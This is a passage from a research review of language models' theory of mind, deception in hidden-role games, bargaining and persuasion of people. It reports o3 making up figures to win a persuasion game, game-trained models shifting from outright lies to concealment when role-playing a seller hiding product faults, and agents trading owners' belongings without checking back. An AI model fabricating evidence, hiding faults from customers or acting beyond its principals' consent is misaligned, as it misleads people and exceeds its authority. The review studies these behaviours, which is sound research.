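Some of these better choices may have come from the targets' own theory of mind. A person who hears someone argue keenly for a proposal can infer that it probably has advantages nobody has mentioned, which the program cannot do. The instructions may have encouraged this inference by telling targets "You should listen to the other player to help make your choice." No experiment measured how often targets reasoned this way, but if they did, they did part of the mental-state reasoning in these games.

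The average target, however, earned a bonus of only nine cents, so few targets ended up with the proposal that was best for them. By design, the persuader's proposal was never the best one for the target.

o3 also invented evidence. The game states only whether a proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect an attribute. In one conversation in Experiment 3, a target said that the health of the oceans mattered most to them. o3 replied that reefs around the turbines in its preferred proposal would raise local biodiversity by more than 20 per cent, and it later predicted a 12 per cent rise in coastal incomes. It must have made up both figures, and it won the game. Against the program such details are useless, because the program counts only the direction of an effect. Moore and colleagues don't report how often o3 did this or how many of its wins depended on it.

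Sending more information does not seem to explain o3's success. In an analysis that accounted for message length, persuaders who disclosed more facts did not win significantly more often. In Experiment 2, longer messages were associated with less success. But o3's messages were about three times as long as people's, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of who was writing.

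### A game that one script can win

The hidden condition against the program may also be a weaker test of theory of mind than it appears. The preferences and missing facts change from game to game, but the player can always succeed by asking what the target knows and likes, working out which two facts to disclose, and disclosing only those. Someone who discovers this procedure can repeat it without thinking about anybody's mind.

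The original study contains some evidence for this. It includes a version of the game with the same logic but no mention of thoughts or beliefs, in which the persuader is a scientist trying to get experiments approved by an automated system. In the ordinary version, o1-preview's success rate tripled when it saw one example of the procedure. One example can hardly give a model a causal understanding of other minds, so it probably showed the model what kind of game it was playing.

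People could learn this as they played up to five games, and some began to win consistently after the first. The models started each game with no record of earlier ones. Part of the human advantage in the hidden condition could therefore come from practice. Giving o3 its own earlier games to read, or comparing it only with people's first games, would test this.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up paper that o3's failure could also come from poor planning over several steps, limited tracking of what it doesn't know, or difficulty with an unusually unhelpful partner. Language models learn mostly from cooperative conversation, in which people tend to say what they care about. A model that expects this will not question a target that shares what it cares about only when asked.

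Whichever explanation is right, not asking is a weakness, though a narrower one than lacking a model of other minds. A persuader, negotiator or adviser who never asks what the other side wants will often get it wrong when the other side doesn't volunteer it.

### Results with newer models

o1-preview and o3 are both old by the standards of 2026. Between them, performance in the hidden condition did not improve. o3 scored 6 per cent and o1-preview somewhere between 10 and 18, so a general gain in reasoning ability did not fix the problem.

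*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that later models are better at a related skill, getting characters to hold particular beliefs without talking to them. The model can send characters in and out of rooms and move objects. To make Olivia believe that the coffee machine is still in the kitchen, for example, it has to get her out of the kitchen before it moves the machine. Harder goals involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

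Each task had a matching quiz, in which the model read a story with the same outcome and answered questions about who believed what. A model passed a quiz only if it answered every question correctly. Pairing tasks with quizzes allows a comparison between literal theory of mind and acting on it in the same situations. The table is calculated from the study's counts for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

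| Model | Passed the quiz | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The first three models have the gap that Riemer and colleagues described, since they were much better at understanding the stories than at bringing them about. GPT-5 has no such gap, and it was the only model to beat the 40 human participants, who scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The comparison is rough because the participants used a click-and-drag display and the models worked in text. GPT-5's results also varied more than people's across settings, such as a hotel or a military base.

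This weakens the claim that language models in general cannot plan a change in somebody's beliefs, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 would do well in the hidden condition of MindGames. The characters in Slater and colleagues' tasks go wherever the model sends them, and what each one believes follows from what they have seen. The model never has to discover a preference, so the task is closer to the revealed condition, in which o3 did far better than people.

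Nobody appears to have published results for the hidden condition with a model newer than o3. Current models might well pass it, because o1-preview needed only a list of possible actions to reach 80 per cent, and companies now train models heavily on tasks that require gathering information before acting. If one did pass, the script could still explain its success, as it could for the people who won every game.

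## How far skill in games carries over to people outside them

Every system described so far had a lot of help from the rules of its game. The table compares that help with what a program can rely on when it talks to a stranger, such as a customer, a voter or someone selling a car.

| What the program has | Diplomacy (CICERO) | Avalon (GRAIL) | Werewolf (Xu and colleagues) | MindGames, hidden condition | Talk with a stranger |
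|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of possible roles or plans | Yes, the legal orders | Yes | Yes | Yes, three proposals | No |
| Known goals of the other players | Yes | Yes, for each side | Yes, for each side | No, but few possibilities | No |
| Events that reveal the truth | Orders, every turn | Quest results, in part | Votes and deaths, in part | The target's final choice | Rarely |
| Permission to lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | To withhold facts | No |
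| Records of human games | 125,261 | 104,423 | None | None | Much text, but rarely with the writer's private aims |
| Length of acquaintance | One game | One game | Ten games | Eight messages | Minutes to years |

Deduction in these games depends on knowing the list of roles. In the five-player Avalon example, two failed quests cleared Eve only because everybody knew that exactly two players were Evil. If nobody knew the number, the same two failures would allow 18 different sets of Evil players, nine of which include Eve.

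Known goals matter for a similar reason. CICERO could discount a promise because it could estimate what the other player would gain by breaking it. A car seller may need cash by Friday, may only be testing the market, or may dislike the buyer, and no rule sets how much a sale is worth to the seller in each case.

A program also rarely gets feedback when it misjudges a stranger. The CICERO team could identify probable lies from the orders and complaints that followed the messages, and GRAIL's network learned from games in which the true roles were revealed. Researchers are starting to collect similar records of ordinary persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations and measured what the listener thought or did after each one. They have kept nearly all the transcripts private, partly because someone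 could use them to train more persuasive models.

Strangers outside a game are easier to read because they don't have a player's permission to lie. In a social-deduction game, Alice will say she isn't Evil whether or not she is, so Eve learns nothing by asking her. But a customer has little reason to lie when a salesperson asks whether price or delivery matters more. Some human targets in MindGames said what they wanted before anyone asked. Strangers are also more trusting outside a game, which makes them easier to deceive.

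A program that interacts with a player only briefly doesn't have to remember them for long, and the player has little time to catch it lying. But the program also learns little about that player, and outside games people often meet again. Kramár and colleagues' agents kept their contracts only when others could punish them later.

### From one game to another

If a model acquires a general social skill by playing one game, it should also play other games better. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tested this with small Qwen3 models. They trained the models on three games with hidden roles:

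- Werewolf, with six players, including a seer and a witch
- Undercover, in which four players share a secret word, two others have a related word, and everyone describes their own word without naming it
- Insider, in which players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word that one of them already knows

They kept three other games for testing. In Spyfall, everyone except the spy knows a secret location. In Chameleon, everyone except the chameleon knows a secret word and gives a one-word clue to it. Resistance is much like the basic version of Avalon, without Merlin.

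Each model first learned to imitate stronger models' turns in 292 games that those models had won. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model held one seat, frozen copies of its imitation-stage self held its teammates' seats, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger model, played the other side. Each starting position was dealt eight times, and each game was scored relative to the other seven. The reward came from winning or losing, apart from a penalty for unreadable moves. Training also penalized the model for drifting from its imitation-stage policy, much as Diplodocus was penalized for drifting from human play, except that this policy was learned from other models.

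For the test, the 4-billion-parameter model played a whole team against Gemma in 360 games of each kind.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Win rate, three trained games | Win rate, three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33% | 39% |
| Untrained, with a strategy guide by GPT-5 | 42% | 43% |
| After imitation | 57% | 40% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 81% | 54% |

Imitation helped a great deal on the trained games but hardly at all on the others, so the transfer came from reinforcement learning. The 15-point gain on held-out games is probably an overestimate. He and colleagues report the main run at the point where it did best on those games, and with a third more training its win rate there fell to 45 per cent. A repeat run ended at 38 per cent, no better than the untrained model, and ten further runs with half as many games per update averaged 46 per cent. A typical gain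 therefore looks closer to seven points. The gains on trained games were much steadier, and every run reached at least 72 per cent.

The skill also did not carry over well to other kinds of games. The ratings of all three model sizes rose across 17 competitive games, mostly because of gains in games with hidden roles. Bargaining improved for two of the sizes, but performance in bluffing, social-strategy and simple one-move games did not change significantly.

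### Finding liars and being one

He et al. also tested the trained model against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent not used in its training. The table shows win rates over all six games, separately for the majority, which has to find the hidden players, and for the hidden side.

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma | 26% | 44% | 61% |
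| Majority, against the new opponent | 31% | 41% | 57% |
| Hidden side, against Gemma | 46% | 52% | 74% |
| Hidden side, against the new opponent | 27% | 38% | 38% |

Reinforcement learning improved the majority about equally against both opponents, but it made the hidden side much better at beating Gemma and no better at beating the other model. He and colleagues infer that the hidden side adapted its deception to the opponent it trained against. If so, researchers may learn little about whether a model would deceive people by training it to deceive other models.

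The majority's result also calls for caution, because copies of one model held all of its seats. After training, the villagers in Werewolf voted unanimously in 64 per cent of rounds, up from 35, often by copying each other. In one game the seer said that two players were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted", and the other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated the sentence word for word. They voted out a werewolf and won. A single trained villager playing with people could not count on them to copy it. Still, copying can't be the whole explanation, because the share of the majority's votes that fell on a hidden player also rose from 47 to 64 per cent in the held-out games, where nobody has a seer's knowledge to copy.

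He and colleagues found that training a model to play every seat prepared it less well for new games than training it to play one whole team. Training a whole team brought the held-out win rate to about 47 per cent, while self-play on both sides reached 43 per cent before the model collapsed into generating endless text. DORA's results in Diplomacy were consistent with this.

They also checked whether the games had changed how the model behaves as an assistant. They ran 290 role-played conversations in which the assistant had a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it was selling. Another language model, GPT-6-Luna, played the customer and judged the answers.

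| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| After imitation | 26% | 27% | 47% |
| After reinforcement learning (180 updates) | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| After further reinforcement learning (240 updates) | 24% | 45% | 31% |

Reinforcement learning replaced the model's outright falsehoods with concealment and vagueness, but did not make it more truthful. The same pattern had appeared in the games, where hidden players made fewer checkable false statements but more often accused players they knew to be innocent. This is some of the most direct evidence that playing these games changes behaviour outside them, although the conversations involved no people.

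### Why question sets transferred less

*Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (Sarangi and Salam, 2026) describes training a small model on questions about what characters in stories believe, rewarding each right answer. The model learned the question sets it trained on, but the skill did not carry over to sets with different characteristics.

The preprint version, *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on each of the seven possible combinations of three question collections. On a fourth collection, the seven trained models scored between 57 and 62 per cent, and the untrained model scored 59. Training on one collection of conversations raised the model's accuracy on two-choice questions from 27 to 92 per cent, but its score for listing which characters knew something in the same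 kind of conversation fell slightly, from 43 to 41.

Another result suggests what the model had learned instead. Hi-ToM is a collection of questions of increasing depth, up to "A thinks that B thinks that C thinks that D thinks". The researchers trained the model on depths 1 to 3 and tested it on all four.

| Depth of the question | Untrained | Trained on depths 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 73% |
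| 2 | 48% | 78% |
| 3 | 29% | 87% |
| 4 | 34% | 94% |

Anyone who follows the characters' beliefs should find deeper questions harder, as the untrained model mostly did. But the trained model did best on the deepest questions, which it had never seen in training. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it had found a pattern in the templates that generate the stories. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, a study of how such collections can mislead, reports that shortcuts of this kind can reach 99 per cent accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks, and that questions about beliefs are especially prone to them.

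*ToM-RL* (2025) claims the opposite. It reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3,200 questions reached 84.5 per cent on Hi-ToM and generalised to unseen collections. The Hi-ToM score is weak support, since Sarangi and Salam found the pattern in that same collection. The claim about unseen collections conflicts with their result more directly. Their published version may reconcile the two results, because it reports occasional gains on unfamiliar tests that appeared unpredictably during training and did not extend to other tests. A researcher who stopped training during one of these gains would see transfer.

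The gains that He and colleagues found on held-out games also came and went during training, so the two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Games may still be better training material, because an opponent's replies vary more than a template does and a model can't win a vote with a trick that depends on a story's wording. But the held-out games closely resembled the trained ones, while Sarangi and Salam tested on material with a different format.

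In *MINDGAMES*, the arena from the 2025 competition, many agents lost because they broke the rules, for instance by sending an invalid move. In Secret Mafia, a few models made so many errors that an agent could climb the ranking by outlasting them, and the organisers conclude that the ranking rewards surviving other players' mistakes as much as playing well. Their rankings for Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma were more reliable. People seldom fail in conversation because of formatting errors, so the part of a Mafia rating that comes from outlasting error-prone models has no use outside the arena.

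### From model opponents to human ones

Agents have done both better and worse with people than with artificial players. DORA's self-taught play did not carry over to people. In MindGames' hidden condition, however, o3 did much better with people than with the scripted target. CICERO, GRAIL and Xu and colleagues' Werewolf agent performed competitively among people.

The systems that succeeded had all learned something from people's games or writing, which is a reasonable requirement for a program that has to deal with people. Their success wasn't much of a test of understanding, though, because most of the human players were novices or unfamiliar with the program, and the results had no lasting consequences for any of them.

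### Bargaining with people for money

In bargaining, as in Diplomacy, both sides can gain from a deal and each wants a larger share. Unlike most conversation, bargaining also gives people a reason to hide what they want.

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had people in a laboratory divide 100 points, worth 40 yen each, with either another person or an agent based on GPT. Player A proposes a split, and player B accepts it or makes a counter-offer. If A rejects the counter-offer, A makes a last offer. Each rejection cuts what A can win to 60 per cent of its value and what B can win to 40 per cent.

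If both players care only about money, the game can be solved by working backward from the last round. In that round, A could keep everything, which would be worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 points. So in the round before, B must offer A 60 points, because 60 × 0.6 = 36, and would keep 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. A should therefore offer B 16 points at the start, and B should accept. But in earlier experiments with the same game, people often rejected low offers, which Fu and colleagues attribute partly to fairness.

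In the experiment, people offered more to other people than to the agent, but they were no more willing to accept an unfair offer from a person than from the agent. They accepted the agent's unfair offers significantly more often when another participant might receive its earnings. Their response to the same offer from the same program therefore depended on who they believed might benefit. An agent that has bargained only with other models has had no chance to learn this. These results also fit the earlier finding that Diplomacy players lied more to CICERO than to each other.

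*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) put people, language models and programs that use Bayes' rule into the same trading game with incentives. The Bayesian programs pushed hard and often rejected offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers. Total gains could be similar despite these differences. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that people adapt to the situation and infer the other side's position, while the four models it tested kept returning to the extremes of the possible range. It also reports that more capable models did not negotiate better.

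That last claim is hard to reconcile with *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which found large differences between models. It used negotiation exercises from business-school courses and measured how two sides divide the "pie", the total they gain by agreeing instead of walking away. If a seller would accept 100 and a buyer would pay 140, the pie is 40, and a price of 116 gives the seller 40 per cent of it.

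In a job negotiation with several issues, the two sides can increase their combined gain if each gives way on the issues that matter less to it. Pairs of students achieved 87 per cent of the maximum combined gain, compared with 96 per cent for pairs of GPT-5 agents and 80 per cent for pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents. Adding one module to track the other side's preferences and another to plan each round helped weaker models a great deal and the best ones very little. The researchers screened 326 models and ranked 13 by having them negotiate with each other.

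Only GPT-5 negotiated with people. In 89 sessions about the price of a property, students always sold and GPT-5 always bought, and the students got about 40 per cent of the value being divided. The difference in roles may explain part of GPT-5's lead. In 55 sessions about a job offer, the students got about 54 per cent, which could easily differ from an even split by chance. These students had just had lessons in negotiating several issues at once, and GPT-5 had the agent's extra modules. So a strong model bargained at least as well as trained students over price and roughly as well over a more complicated deal. The stakes were modest, consisting of course credit, feedback and a lottery.

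In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded employees' actual belongings in an office marketplace without checking back with the owners. The agents bargained only with each other, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would negotiate with people.

### Persuading people who are not playing

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, which did not involve a game. People rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or a model. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to persuade by giving information.

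Some of the human persuaders had won their places through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and were paid to research them. All the persuaders except the ordinary participants competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the shift in opinion compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, in points on the 100-point scale.

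| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | Lead of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it closed little of the gap in persuasiveness. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

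The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the average number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, while the average number of accurate claims predicted it less well. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to listeners' sense that the persuader had lied.

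The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more, and the link with claims is a correlation between 13 group averages. But the simplest reading is that the AI won by supplying more material, without knowing more about its listener. The human conversations fit this reading. In most of them, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

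In the last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children. After a text conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type each message during the conversation and could not paste in prepared text, which may have held them back. The experiment does not show how they would compare face to face.

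Most of the effect wore off. In a September 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

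### Do games overstate social skill, or understate it?

One argument that games overstate the models' skill is that the rules supply much of what the models would otherwise have to infer. GRAIL and CICERO could not do their calculations without a list of roles and known payoffs. Training didn't make up for this either. In work by He and colleagues, models that lied got no better against a new opponent after training, and Sarangi and Salam's trained model failed when the questions changed form. People who were on their guard followed CICERO's suggestions about half as often as they followed each other's.

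A model that plays these games badly may still persuade people outside them, partly because those people are less guarded. Everyone at a Clocktower table knows that others are lying and loses by believing them, while someone reading a message about a charity has no such reason for suspicion. Disclosing facts at random also rarely works in MindGames, because some facts backfire, whereas an irrelevant fact in ordinary conversation usually does little harm. If each claim independently had a 3 per cent chance of moving a listener, the chance that at least one would do so would be 31 per cent with 12 claims and 68 per cent with 37. A persuader who can write many claims quickly therefore doesn't need to know which one will work. This fits the conclusion of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*.

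Both cases are persuasive because they concern different skills, reading people and influencing them. Game results probably overstate how well a model can read a stranger, since almost all the evidence comes from games with a closed list of roles. They probably understate how far a model can influence people who aren't expecting an opponent. Bargaining requires both skills, because a bargainer who misjudges what the other side wants loses money however much it writes. GPT-5's near-even result in the job negotiation suggests that its advantage is smaller in bargaining, though 55 sessions with one model are too few to be sure.

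No published study seems to have checked whether models with higher game ratings have more effect on people. Zhu and colleagues came closest, but they ranked 13 models and tested only one with people. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as the most consistently persuasive model in their earlier experiments, and it also ranked above GPT-5.4, another model they used, in Patel's Clocktower games. Two rankings of a single pair of models would agree by chance half the time. If all 13 of Zhu and colleagues' models negotiated with people, the correlation between their ratings and their results would have to reach about 0.55 to be significant by the usual test. With the six models that Hackenburg and colleagues used, it would have to reach 0.81.
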